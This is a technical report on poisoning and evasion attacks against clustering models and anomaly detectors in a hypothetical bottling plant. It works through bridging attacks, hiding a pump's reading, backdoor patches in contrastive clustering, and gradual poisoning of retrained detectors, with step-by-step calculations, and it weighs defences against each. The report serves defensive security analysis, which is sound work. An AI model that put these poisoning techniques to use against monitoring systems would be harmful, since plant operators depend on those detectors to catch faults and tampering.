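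Vassilev and colleagues describe three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's structure and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, but may be able to query it. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, such as a contractor who knows that the plant uses k-means with two groups but has never seen its settings. Mohus and Li found that the attacker's knowledge greatly affects how well attacks on unsupervised models work.

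NIST defines harm somewhat differently from Biggio and colleagues, who wrote about clustering. They describe privacy violations in terms of a system's users, while NIST includes any restricted or proprietary information, which suits a plant whose secrets are flow rates and recipes. NIST defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives". This definition can apply without labels if someone has written the objectives down, but those for the pump clusters are mainly in the planner's head.

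Some industrial cases fit the categories badly. The taxonomy mentions detectors for industrial control systems that firms retrain to keep up with drift, which lets an attacker teach them false signals so that a later attack goes unnoticed. It classifies this as an availability attack, although a missed attack seems closer to its definition of an integrity violation. It also notes that availability poisoning usually shows up in measures such as precision and recall, which the tank model does not have. The generator of synthetic records has no clear place in the taxonomy, because the part on generative AI deals mostly with language models, while one of the attacks on GANs appears under predictive AI. A plant can use the vocabulary without worrying much about which category applies, as long as it writes down the actual consequence, such as "a jammed valve raises no alarm".

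### Poisoning, evasion and other bad data

Poisoning changes what a model learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants, while evasion changes only what a finished model receives. Write *M* with subscript *D* for a model trained on data *D*, and *x* for a new reading. The harm in each case is then a difference between two outputs:

$$\text{Poisoning: } M_{D'}(x)\neq M_D(x)\qquad\text{Evasion: } M_D(x')\neq M_D(x)$$

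When the outlet valve jammed, the tank model received a reading of (0.60, 0.15) and its error was 0.21, enough to raise the alarm. An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged but feeds it a false flow of 0.38. If the model rebuilds the reading as (0.57, 0.39), the largest error is 0.03 and there is no alarm. In a poisoning attack, the model receives the true flow of 0.15, but false training data have led it to accept such flows. It might rebuild the reading as (0.58, 0.21), with an error of 0.06. Evasion works only while the false readings continue, but the effect of poisoning lasts until the plant replaces the model or retrains it on clean data.

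Clustering can make this distinction less clear. Biggio and colleagues argue that it has no test phase in which a finished model is applied to new data, so an attacker can act only on the data being grouped. This holds if the planner regroups all the pumps every month. But if the planner keeps the centres at 1.2 and 4.2 and assigns each new reading to the nearer one, the boundary lies at 2.7. A false reading of 2.5 then puts a rough pump in the group centred at 1.2, which is evasion.

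Bad data can also have causes other than an attack on the model. A faulty sensor gives wrong readings by accident, and drift occurs when the process changes while the readings remain correct. Ordinary data tampering is deliberate but isn't aimed at the model, as when a shift leader inflates output figures to earn a bonus. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes flaws that arise without an attacker and conventional cyberattacks.

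These definitions therefore depend largely on intent, which sensor data do not record. Suppose a technician calibrates the tank's level sensor badly, so that it reads 0.05 too high. If the plant trains the autoencoder on those readings, the model learns the same false relation between level and flow as it would if an intruder had added 0.05 to every correct reading. The miscalibration is a fault and the intrusion is poisoning, even though they produce identical models. Checking the sensor against a second instrument would reveal the error in either case, so the plant can check without first determining intent.

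An operator who alters readings to avoid alarms is harder to classify. Suppose the tank model raises false alarms all night, and the operator replaces the flow value with one that stops them. The operator means no harm to the plant, but the change is deliberate and meant to alter the model's output, so it is evasion under both definitions. The altered values may then enter the historian and the next month's training data. The operator probably never thought about retraining, so this does not quite fit the term "poisoning", although the model still learns from false data. Disciplining the operator would be a poor response on its own, because it would not fix the false alarms that led to the change.

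The pump contractor differs from the shift leader for the same reason. If the planner read every vibration value personally, inflating the readings would be ordinary fraud. When the planner relies on clusters, the contractor gets the extra visits by changing what the model does, so inflating the readings becomes an attack on machine learning, even if the contractor has never heard of clustering.

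A supplier can also deliver biased data without intending harm. Suppose the pump maker's sample vibration records all come from new pumps in a cool test hall. The records are genuine, but a model trained on them will classify an ordinary August afternoon at the bottling plant as abnormal. Arp and colleagues call this sampling bias, meaning the data do not represent the conditions in which the model will be used. They consider some bias unavoidable in most cases and suggest building several estimates of the true conditions and analyzing each separately. The plant could do this by training one model on the maker's records and another on its own.

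The verdict changes if the maker knowingly leaves out records of pumps that wore out early, because that would be a deliberate attempt to shape the model's behavior. Neither framework mentions withholding records. NIST describes control of training data as inserting or modifying records, and Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add them. A plant that relies on data from others should still count selective omission as poisoning, because it can distort what a model treats as normal even when all the remaining data is accurate.

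### Who could alter the bottling plant's data

Neither framework deals with factories in particular, so the table below applies them to the bottling plant by inference.

| Point | Who could make a change | Access needed | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Technician, inspection contractor | Physical access to the instrument, or responsibility for calibrating it | Live readings, and training data later |
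| Historian | Database administrator, engineer with editing rights, intruder on the server | Permission to write or change stored records | Training data, and any model that reads stored values |
| Supplier feed | The supplier, or anyone who handles the file on its way | Control of the records before the plant imports them | Training data |
| Retraining pipeline | Data engineer, IT staff, outside integrator | Permission to change the choice of data, the code or the alarm threshold | The next version of the model |
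| Purchased model | The maker, its own suppliers, whoever installs updates | Control of the model or its software before delivery or during an update | The model itself |

An attacker at the sensor can change both live data and future training data, but usually for only one measurement. This restricts an attack on the tank, because a false level combined with a true flow may produce the mismatch that the autoencoder is meant to detect. A pump has only one vibration value, so a false one can't be checked against anything else in the record.

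The historian holds every measurement, including old ones, which gives an attacker much wider reach. But the tank model takes its live readings from the supervisory system, so changing the historian cannot suppress a current alarm and could affect the model only after the next retraining. The pump clusters are built directly from historian data, and a change there could alter the planner's schedule at the next monthly run.

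Few people have access to the retraining pipeline, but an attacker who does can do the most harm. Choosing an unsuitable month to represent normal operation would be enough, without altering any readings. If the plant buys its model, people outside the plant have this power instead. Vassilev and colleagues call designing models that withstand this kind of supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

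The supplier that receives the synthetic records has none of these powers. It can only read the records and cannot query the generator that produced them.

### How realistic the research assumptions are

Attack papers often give the attacker more access than outsiders have in practice. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions behind six kinds of attack with what 271 practitioners said a third party could reach in their AI systems. "Third party" meant anyone at all, as opposed to employees and clients. All six attacks were possible against at least some of the systems, but the conditions that research usually assumes were often rare.

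| Assumption in research | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|
| The attacker can alter training data | 71.6% said third parties had no access, 6.6% said the data were public |
| A white-box attacker can evade the model | The conditions held for 4.1% |
| A black-box attacker can evade the model | The conditions held for 34.6% |
| The attacker can send 100 to 1,000 queries | 4.8% allowed this many, 36.5% allowed none and about 16% set no limit |

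The attacks in eight of eleven black-box evasion papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries. The poisoning papers had a similar problem. Grosse and colleagues used a review of 16 of them, in which 13 described attacks that altered 10% to 30% of the training data and the other three described attacks that altered more. In the survey, companies tended to take either a large share of their data from public sources or none.

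Among participants whose training data third parties could not access, about 42% still took some of it from public sources, where a stranger might have altered it first. Of all participants, 48.1% also adapted models from outside, and Grosse and colleagues note that an attacker who tampers with such a model does not need to touch the company's own data.

For the bottling plant, these figures are useful mainly for judging the threat from strangers. The survey relied on practitioners' reports of channels they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher. It also excluded access by employees and clients when it counted vulnerable systems, although insiders and contractors are the people who handle a plant's data. The pump contractor takes every vibration reading and could alter all of the training data for the clusters, well above the usual assumption of 10%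 to 30%, which is itself too high for a stranger.

The share of altered records is also an awkward measure for sensor data. A poisoning attack on images typically alters only some of them, often slightly. An attacker with access to the tank's flow sensor could change the flow value in every record but none of the level values. Results from image data may therefore be of little use in estimating how many false readings the tank model can tolerate.

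Researchers also tend to assume that attackers know a lot about machine learning and little about the process. In a plant, the reverse is probably true. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 37.8% of participants relied on an expert in their model's subject, which may mean that an attacker needs such expertise too. An experienced operator knows which flow is believable for a half-full tank and sees the model's alarms all day without having to query it. Grosse and colleagues recommend more study of attackers who can see a model's outputs but cannot choose its inputs.

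Most known attacks outside the laboratory used simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without calculating an optimal change. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because it requires control over the training process, but they document several cases, including large campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to defeat Gmail's spam filter. The filter, like Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the VirusTotal service, kept learning from whatever data it received.

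### Full knowledge as a worst case

White-box tests are useful even though few real attackers know everything. Suppose two attackers can make the same changes to the tank's data, but only one knows the model's weights and threshold. The informed attacker could make any change the other makes, so the other can do no more damage than the informed attacker's best attack. If the plant could find that best attack, it would have an upper limit on the harm from anyone with the same access, however much they knew.

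In practice, a white-box test may miss the strongest attack. Biggio and colleagues generally cannot calculate the best attack on a clustering algorithm, so they use approximate searches instead. Such a test can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there is none.

Keeping a model secret is also a weak reason to skip such tests. An attacker can sometimes train a substitute model on similar data, work out an attack on it and use that attack on the real model. An attacker may also learn how the real model works, because staff leave, makers sell the same monitoring package to many plants, and some packages contain open-source software that anyone can read. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues note that the malware tool they studied is open source, so an attacker could know its features completely.

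Defences benefit most from tests against strong attackers. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences against evasion that seemed to work against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. In one study, researchers got past 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and in another, researchers defeated 13 defences by tailoring attacks to each one. These results come mostly from supervised models, but a plant that tests a new safeguard only against an attacker who doesn't know about it could also overestimate its protection.

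A white-box test should give the tester detailed knowledge of the model but limit what they can change. For the tank model, the tester would work on an offline copy, with access to its weights and the alarm threshold of 0.10, but could alter only the flow reading, and only within the sensor's range. If the tester can hide a jammed valve under those conditions, the alarm depends on one flow sensor's readings being genuine. The test does not show how likely anyone is to tamper with that sensor. To judge that, the plant's operators would need to consider who has access to it and what they would gain. If the tester can also change the level reading, the alarm will almost certainly fail, because a person who controls both inputs can replay the readings from a normal afternoon.

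## Attacks on clustering

Clustering algorithms group pumps by comparing their readings, so a false reading for one pump can move another pump into a different group. If service schedules are based on these groups, an attacker can change a pump's schedule without altering that pump's data.

### How three readings join two groups

Suppose the bottling plant has six pumps that vibrate at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 millimetres per second. With a merging limit, or "cut", of 0.5, single linkage finds a quiet group of three and a rough group of three, because the gap from 1.4 to 3.0 is larger than the cut. If someone adds records at 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, no gap is larger than 0.4, so all nine records end up in one group. This is called bridging, and Biggio and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Dutrisac and Skillicorn.

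The number of false readings an attacker needs depends on the width of the gap and on the cut. The number of pumps makes no difference, so the same three readings would join two groups of 300 pumps.

K-means with two groups gives a different result. The original centres are 1.2 and 3.2, and the false reading at 2.2 lies exactly halfway between them. If it joins the quiet group, the centres settle at 1.52 and 3.05. If it joins the rough group, they settle at 1.35 and 2.88. Either way, the six real pumps stay in their original groups. The centres would hardly move in larger groups. With 300 pumps around each original centre, the quiet centre would shift by about 0.005.

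The six pumps need 15 visits a year on the planner's usual schedule. After single linkage merges them, the planner has no basis for treating them differently. Servicing all six yearly would leave the rough pumps nine visits short, while servicing them all quarterly would add nine unnecessary visits. Under k-means, the schedule for these pumps does not change, but the boundary between the groups moves from 2.2 to about 2.29, so a new pump at 2.25 would get one visit a year instead of four.

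K-means, which groups records to keep the total squared distance to their centres small, has a different weakness. An attacker could replace the three bridging readings with a single false reading of 7.0, which is within the sensor's range. Keeping the real groups apart and putting the false reading with the rough pumps gives a total of about 11.0, while giving the false reading its own group and merging all six pumps gives about 6.2. Software that tries several sets of starting centres and keeps the result with the lowest total would merge the pumps, so one false record would do the same damage as the bridge.

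A planner would probably notice records for three pumps that nobody had installed. Bridging is more plausible if the plant clusters thousands of separate readings or pools data from several sites, or if someone can alter the records of existing pumps.

### Experiments on single linkage

Biggio and colleagues tested bridging five times on each of three datasets. They assumed an attacker who knows the data and the algorithm completely and adds one false record at a time.

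| Data | Genuine records per run | False records | Clusters after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in two dimensions | 80 | Up to 20 (20% of the total) | About 7 to 14, from 4 |
| Malware, described by six features of its web traffic | 475 | Up to 25 (5%) | About 20 to 25 |
| Handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6 | 990 | Up to 10 (1%) | 100, from 3 |

The paper gives the starting number of malware clusters as about nine in one place and three in another, so it is hard to say how much that grouping changed. The result for the digits is clearer, because the number of clusters reached 100, the most the experiment allowed, when only 0.2% of the data (about two images) was false.

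Bridging produced more clusters instead of one large one because, after each false record, Biggio and colleagues let the algorithm move its cut to whatever level came closest to the original grouping. For the six pumps, lowering the cut from 0.5 to 0.3 would undo the bridge, because real neighbours are only 0.2 apart and the false readings are 0.4 apart. If real neighbours were also 0.4 apart, the lower cut would split the groups into single pumps. Something similar happened to the digits. The final clusters rarely mixed different digits, but each original cluster was split into pieces. A working plant has no untouched grouping to guide its choice of cut, so the same false records could do more damage there.

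Records placed at random were much less harmful. They disturbed the two-dimensional data, but in the malware and digit experiments the algorithm gave each one a cluster of its own, because a random record with many features usually lands far from everything else. Someone who types arbitrary values into dozens of sensor channels would probably create an obvious outlier. But extra features are poor protection against a skilled attacker, since the attack on the digits, which had 784 features each, needed the fewest false records.

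*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* describes an attack on Malheur, a tool that groups malware by what it does when it runs. Biggio and colleagues met the need for real samples by adding actions to existing malware while leaving its malicious functions intact. Poisoned samples making up 3% of the data could completely subvert the grouping. This is better evidence of a practical threat than the digit experiment, although the attacker still had full knowledge and the tool still relied on single linkage.

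### Attacks without full knowledge

*A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) assumes an attacker who can see the data but does not know which algorithm groups them. The attacker alters existing records, submits the altered data, looks at the resulting groups and tries again, 110 times in all. The search favours changes that disturb the grouping most while altering only a few values, each by a small amount.

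The experiments tested k-means, spectral clustering (which groups records using a network of their similarities) and Ward's method (which merges the clusters whose combination adds least to the spread within groups). The data were clothing images, photographs and newsgroup articles. Larger alterations to the data moved the groupings further from the originals, and k-means was more robust than spectral clustering on the images.

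In another experiment, they altered only the record nearest to the other group. On images of the digits 2 and 3, changing about 30 of the 784 pixels in one image caused Ward's method to put 12 images in the wrong group. With k-means, altering one record misplaced two records in a set of wheat-seed measurements and five in a set of hand positions. The damage was small in the wheat-seed data, which is probably the most similar of the three to pump data because each record consists of a few physical measurements.

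The pump contractor could not easily copy this attack. If the contractor learned the groups only from the monthly service schedule, 110 attempts would take more than nine years. But Cinà and colleagues also found that false records prepared on one sample of 1,600 images damaged the grouping of a second sample from the same source. A contractor who had vibration data from other factories could prepare false records on that data instead.

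Such searches are slow because each attempt groups all the data again. Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Sonic*, sped up the search with a stand-in algorithm that updates only the altered records. With 1% of a set of digit images altered, their attack ran about 27 times faster than one that regrouped all the data. They then tested whether records prepared against one algorithm also disrupted the groupings produced by others. The table gives the similarity between the groupings before and after the attack, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than chance. In all four tests, they prepared the records against HDBSCAN*, an algorithm that looks for crowded regions in the data.

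| Clustering method | Digits, 1% altered slightly | Digits, 10% altered more | News texts, 5% altered slightly | News texts, 10% altered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Ward's method | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Single linkage did badly in every test, even with 1% of the records altered. The other methods look much safer, but this is partly because the attack was not aimed at them. Villani and colleagues also attacked each method directly, which lowered the similarity for Ward's method in the last column from 0.93 to about 0.58.

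None of these experiments used sensor data from a plant, and the percentages may not apply to one. In a plant with 40 pumps, one false record is 2.5% of the data. Pumps may also be spread more evenly between quiet and rough than digits are between 0 and 1, which would leave narrower gaps between clusters for an attacker to bridge.

### Hiding one record

An attacker may prefer to move a single pump into another group and leave the rest alone. Suppose someone reports the roughest pump's reading as 1.2 instead of 3.4. Single linkage and k-means both then put that pump in the quiet group, so it is scheduled for yearly service. The other five pumps stay in their groups, so nothing in the new schedule looks wrong. The attacker needs access to one reading and must know approximately what a healthy pump's reading would be.

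Biggio and colleagues tested this kind of attack by gradually altering 100 images of the digit 3 to make them join a cluster of 6s. With moderate changes, the 3s joined the 6s and the clusters of 0s and 1s remained intact, though the altered images still looked much like 3s. Larger changes worked less well because some of the moderately altered images had linked the rest to the 6s, and moving them closer to the 6s broke that link. An attacker who alters samples too much may therefore fail to hide some of them.

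A better clustering algorithm cannot help when the only measurement for each pump is a single vibration value. If a pump's vibration is falsely recorded as 1.2, any sensible measure will place it with the quiet pumps, and that grouping is correct for the data supplied. Biggio and colleagues expected that methods based on averages might resist bridging better than single linkage, but they did not expect these methods to necessarily resist hiding. More measurements per pump would help if different people or instruments supplied them, because a pump with a false vibration value and a true bearing temperature would probably fall between the groups.

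### Clustering with neural networks

Some plants may cluster camera images or raw vibration signals, which are too complex for k-means to handle well directly. Deep clustering uses a neural network to turn each image or signal into a simpler description and assign it to a group. The trained network then sorts new inputs without further training, so an attacker can use evasion as well as poisoning.

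Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra tested evasion on six deep clustering networks in *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models* (2022). They trained a generator to add small disturbances to images, using the probabilities the target network gave for each group. On STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, the agreement between the strongest network's groups and the true categories fell from 0.87 to 0.14, where 1 is perfect. Most of the altered images landed in a few large groups. The attacker had to know the dataset and send thousands of batches of queries, far more than an outsider could send to a plant's model.

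They also attacked Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs of faces and reveals only the final groups. They prepared the images using their own network, and the groups' agreement with the true identities fell from about 0.97 to 0.62. The test used only 280 images at a time, but it suggests that buying a product whose workings are hidden does not remove the risk.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoning of networks that learn by making two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and giving both copies a similar description. The researchers put small coloured patches on 5% to 20% of the training images. A patch that survives the alterations is an easy feature to match, so the network starts to treat it as a sign of what the image shows. The finished network grouped ordinary images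 almost as well as before, but it could put images with the wrong patch in the wrong group.

The damage varied between datasets, and the researchers used the true categories to decide which images got which patch, so their tests show what the attack can do under conditions that favour the attacker. When they put the patches on images given to an unpoisoned network, accuracy on one dataset fell only from 89.5% to 89.0%, so the weakness came from the poisoned training. It is not yet known whether a repeated pattern in vibration signals would have the same effect, but training networks this way on sensor data would similarly reward reliance on the pattern.

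### Why a good quality score proves little

Engineers often judge a clustering by a score that needs no labels. A common one is the silhouette score, which for each record is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is the record's average distance to the others in its own group and *b* its average distance to the records in the nearest other group. The average over all records is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart.

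The real readings from the six pumps score 0.87. If someone falsely reports the roughest pump's reading as 1.2, the score rises to 0.89, because the false value sits in the middle of the quiet group and makes it tighter. The score measures how neatly the numbers fall into groups, not where they came from.

Bridging is easier to notice. With the three false readings added, the k-means grouping scores 0.61, and single linkage produces one group, which has no score because the formula needs at least two. A sudden drop is therefore worth investigating. But real readings of 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 from three pumps would lower the score by the same amount, and pumps that wear gradually will pass through those values.

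An attack can succeed even when the operator runs the clustering several times and keeps the best-scoring result. Cinà and colleagues ran k-means on the news articles from 20 different starting points and kept the grouping with the highest silhouette score, but their attack still did significant damage. Comparing the clusters with true labels, which a plant does not have, can also miss an attack. The networks that Zhou and colleagues poisoned still scored close to normal on clean images.

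### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to avoid single linkage unless there is a good reason to use it. Complete linkage measures the distance between the farthest members of two clusters. With a cut of 1.0, it can never put the pumps at 1.0 and 3.4 together, however many readings someone adds between them, though the false readings may form a third group or draw in a real pump. The comparison by Villani and colleagues supports the change, but they also mention a later attack designed for complete linkage. However, complete linkage also breaks up real groups that are long and thin, such as pumps at every stage of wear, so an engineer would have to check that the new groups still make sense for maintenance.

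A more robust distance can limit the effect of extreme values. K-medians uses medians as centres and minimises the total distance, where k-means minimises the total squared distance. With the false reading of 7.0, the total is 4.6 if the two real groups stay separate and 6.0 if they merge, so they stay separate. With a false reading of 9.0, the totals are 6.6 and 6.0, so the groups merge. An attacker therefore needs a larger false reading against k-medians, but the weakness remains. The method is easy to try on pump data, though this small calculation can't replace a test on the plant's own records.

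Trimming removes the records that fit worst before the final centres are calculated. In the bridging example, k-means with centres at 1.52 and 3.05 fits the reading at 2.2 worst. If the plant removes it, recalculates the centres and repeats this twice, all three false readings are removed and the centres return to 1.2 and 3.2. Removing the three worst readings at once would discard a real pump, the one at 1.0, and keep the false reading at 1.8. Trimming also requires someone to decide how many records to remove. The greater danger is that a pump about to fail may fit neither group and be removed first, so the plant should send trimmed records to a technician instead of discarding them.

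Tests by Villani and colleagues give some reason for caution about automatic trimming. Density-based algorithms such as DBSCAN already set aside isolated records as noise, but on the digits with 1% of the records altered, DBSCAN's grouping had a similarity of only 0.07 to the original, nearly as bad as single linkage. These algorithms differ from trimmed k-means, so the result does not establish how well trimming would work.

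A stability test repeats the clustering on parts of the data and checks whether the same pumps stay together. When any one of the six original pumps is left out, the rest stay in the same two groups. After the bridge is added, leaving out one record at a time breaks the large group in five of nine cases, so the planner can see that the merger depends on very few readings. An attacker could make the bridge harder to break by supplying each false reading twice, though this requires more false records. The test would never flag a hidden pump.

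Biggio and colleagues consider stable groupings secure against some untargeted disturbances, such as random noise, but warn that results on stability do not directly apply to deliberate attacks. For a few hundred pumps, the repeated runs take little computing time. They mainly take up the planner's time, because real pumps near a boundary will also change groups and need to be checked.

Adversarial training, an option only for neural networks, adds deliberately disturbed inputs to the training data so that the network learns to group them correctly. Chhabra and colleagues attacked RUC, a network trained this way, and its agreement with the true categories on STL-10 fell from 0.78 to 0.25. The training had some effect, since it generally took larger disturbances to break RUC than the other networks. RUC's developers had tested it against attacks designed for supervised models. Training it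 on disturbances designed to attack clustering might work better, but Chhabra and colleagues expect this to need a lot of computing power. They also tried an anomaly detector as a filter, but it caught only 12% to 19% of the altered images.

Zhou and colleagues tried to repair poisoned networks by retraining them on a small set of clean, unlabeled images, with a clean network as the teacher. This restored much of the clustering ability but did not completely remove the influence of the patches. It also requires a network trained without any poisoned data, and a plant that had one could usually use it instead of repairing the poisoned network.

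## Poisoning anomaly detectors through retraining

When plants retrain an anomaly detector to keep up with drift, they usually train it on readings the current detector accepted as normal. This keeps obviously wrong readings out of the training data, but anyone who can supply readings just inside the alarm limit can influence the next limit.

### A detector with a moving centre

The bottling plant has ten filling pumps whose motors normally run at 60 °C. Suppose each motor has its own very simple detector, which stores a centre *c* and raises an alarm when a reading *x* is more than *r* = 2 °C away from it. After every reading it accepts, the detector moves the centre a hundredth of the way towards that reading:

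$$c_{\text{new}}=c+\frac{x-c}{100}$$

The centre is a running average that gives less weight to older readings. If a motor settles at 59 °C after a change of lubricant, the centre moves 63% of the way to that temperature in 100 readings, and nobody has to adjust the alarm.

A shift leader wants to run one pump above its permitted speed, which would heat the motor to 65 °C. Raising the speed all at once would set off the alarm, so the shift leader raises it gradually. The detector accepts a reading of exactly *c* + 2, and the centre then moves by 2/100, or 0.02 °C, so the next reading can be 0.02 °C higher. After 100 readings the centre has moved a full radius, from 60 °C to 62 °C. After 150 it is at 63 °C, and the detector accepts 65 °C. At one reading a minute, this takes two and a half hours. The sensor works correctly throughout, and an intruder could get the same result by forging its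 readings.

The attack is much harder if one detector serves all ten pumps. Call a reading hostile if someone has deliberately pushed it to the edge, and let *v* be the share of hostile readings. The rest stay at the true mean of 60 °C. If the centre is a distance *s* above the true mean, a hostile reading moves it up by *r*/100 and an ordinary reading moves it back by *s*/100. The average change per reading is

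$$\Delta s=\frac{vr-(1-v)s}{100}$$

The upward push stays the same while the pull back grows with *s*, so the centre settles where the two cancel out:

$$s=\frac{vr}{1-v}$$

With one hostile pump in ten, the centre can shift by at most *s* = 0.1 × 2 / 0.9, or 0.22 °C. It moves half that distance in about 77 readings and then slows down. The shift leader can run the motor at 62.22 °C without an alarm, but not at 65 °C, however long the attack lasts. If 20% of the pumps are hostile, the limit rises to 0.50 °C, and if a third are, it rises to 1 °C.

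When hostile readings make up 50% of the total, the shift equals the radius. With any larger share, the centre passes 62 °C and the ordinary readings at 60 °C start to trigger alarms. The detector then stops learning from the ordinary readings, so they no longer pull the centre back and the attacker can move it any distance.

Real readings vary, which lowers this tipping point. Suppose the ordinary readings are spread evenly between 59 and 61 °C. Once the centre has moved 1 °C, the coolest of them fall outside the radius, so the ordinary readings pull the centre back less strongly. The tipping point then drops from a half to a third.

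### What Kloft and Laskov proved

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied the same update rule, with *n* in place of 100, for records with any number of features. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector and its data and can add records but not change existing ones. They proved that the attacker's best strategy is to place every added record at the edge, in the direction of the reading the attacker wants accepted. If the attacker supplies all the new records, *i* of them move the centre *i*/*n* radii. For the pump motor, this is 0.02 °C per reading, as calculated above.

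For a mixture of hostile and ordinary records, they give the expected movement in radii, *D*, after *i* records:

$$E(D_i)=\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-v}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{v}{1-v}$$

The part in square brackets rises from 0 towards 1, so the movement never exceeds *v*/(1 − *v*) radii. Multiplying by *r* gives the same limit as the pump calculation. The proof applies only while the detector accepts all ordinary records, so it does not cover what happens beyond the tipping point.

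The detector is vulnerable largely because it discards old readings. If it instead averaged every reading since installation, each new one would count for less. Starting from 100 readings, an attacker in full control would need at least 348 hostile readings to move the centre 1.5 radii, compared with 150 when old readings are discarded. Moving it three radii would take at least 1,909, compared with 300. But a detector that kept every reading would also adapt very slowly to a replaced motor. Kloft and Laskov looked for a compromise by varying which old record the detector discards when a new one arrives. The attacker still made steady progress when the detector discarded the oldest record, a random one or the one most similar to the new record.

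In a test on real web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers, the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. The formula for the limit implies that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to hide them. In a simulation of one attack with a predicted share of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

Supplying 15% of the traffic on a busy website could be very expensive for an attacker. At a plant, an attacker's share of the data depends on how many sensors feed the same detector. Someone who controls the only sensor supplies all of the data. Pooling data from ten pumps cuts one pump's share to 10%, but pumps are never quite identical, so the shared detector needs a wider radius and will miss smaller faults.

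### Tests on a water-treatment plant

An autoencoder has no single centre whose movement researchers can calculate, so they test poisoning on recorded data. Much of this work uses SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a dataset from a scaled-down, six-stage water purification plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It contains 51 signals, recorded every second, including water levels, flows and the states of pumps and valves. The data cover seven days of normal operation and four days during which researchers carried out 36 attacks.

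Each attack aims at a physical effect. For instance, a false low reading from a level sensor makes the controller keep filling a full tank until it overflows. A small deviation from the true reading would do no harm, so the attacker needs the detector to accept a large one. Poisoning the detector beforehand is a way to make this possible.

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to poison an autoencoder so that it would accept ten of these attacks. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector but controls only the sensor, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value. The detector retrains only on readings that raise no alarm. The poisoning succeeds only if the retrained detector accepts the attack and still raises no false alarms on normal data.

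The autoencoder monitored the falsified signal and one related signal, such as the level of a tank and the flow into it. Tests on artificial signals had suggested that attacks as large as the recorded ones were impossible to hide, so Kravchik and Shabtai made them smaller. They could then hide four of the ten attacks. One of the four was now so small that the detector missed it even without poisoning, but lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 made that attack impossible to hide. Adding two more related signals to the model blocked the other three. They concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

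A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reported a less reassuring result in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They simulated seven of the ten attacks, all on water-level sensors, against autoencoders that modelled three or four signals. The attacker again had full knowledge and controlled one sensor. The table shows how many of the seven attacks each of two poisoning methods could hide, depending on how many consecutive readings the autoencoder processed together. The last column gives the unpoisoned detector's F1 score on all the attacks in SWaT. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1.

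| Readings per input | Hidden by the simpler method | Hidden by the gradient method | F1 without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 0.846 (measured with 1 reading) |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 0.826 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 0.831 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0.828 |

Longer inputs also made the successful attacks slower. The researchers supplied the false data in stretches and retrained the detector after each one. With two readings per input, the simpler method needed one stretch for four of the attacks and 11 for the hardest. With 30 readings, it needed between 5 and 39. At a plant that retrains every month, 39 stretches would take more than three years if each one needed its own retraining. In that time, an operator might notice the strange readings or ordinary drift might undo the attacker's work, as Kravchik and colleagues mention.

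### Why the two studies disagree

The number of modelled signals does not explain the difference, although adding signals blocked three attacks in the 2020 study. Both studies included attempts to hide two attacks on the level sensor of the first tank, using the same four signals, a threshold of 0.2 and two readings per input. Both attempts failed in the 2020 study, even at the smallest size tested, but in the 2021 study one or two stretches of false data were enough to hide each attack.

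Other differences in design probably account for much of the gap:

- The 2020 study used the false values recorded in SWaT, some of which were extreme. In one attack the level reading was 1.81 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. The 2021 study applied similar changes to normal data, and none was larger than the normal range. It also left out the three attacks on flow and pressure sensors, which had been the largest of the ten.
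- The 2021 autoencoder could output values between −1 and 1, while its normal data lay between −0.5 and 0.5. This left room for it to learn to rebuild readings outside the normal range.
- SWaT does not record what a falsified sensor would truly have shown. In 2020 the researchers had to work out starting values for the poisoning from the false readings. In 2021 they knew the true values because they had built the attacks from normal data.

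All three changes helped the attacker, but the 2021 paper does not test them separately, so it isn't clear how much each one mattered. Someone who controls a sensor can normally see its true readings, which makes the later study more realistic in this respect. The attacks in the earlier study are closer in size to those that researchers carried out on the plant.

The 2021 results are enough to reject the general claim that autoencoders resist poisoning because they model a physical process, but they are weaker evidence about a detector for a whole plant. Neither study poisoned a model of all 51 signals, and both used only recorded data, so they did not test how a running plant would respond to the false readings. Computing the false data also took too long for an attacker to do it live.

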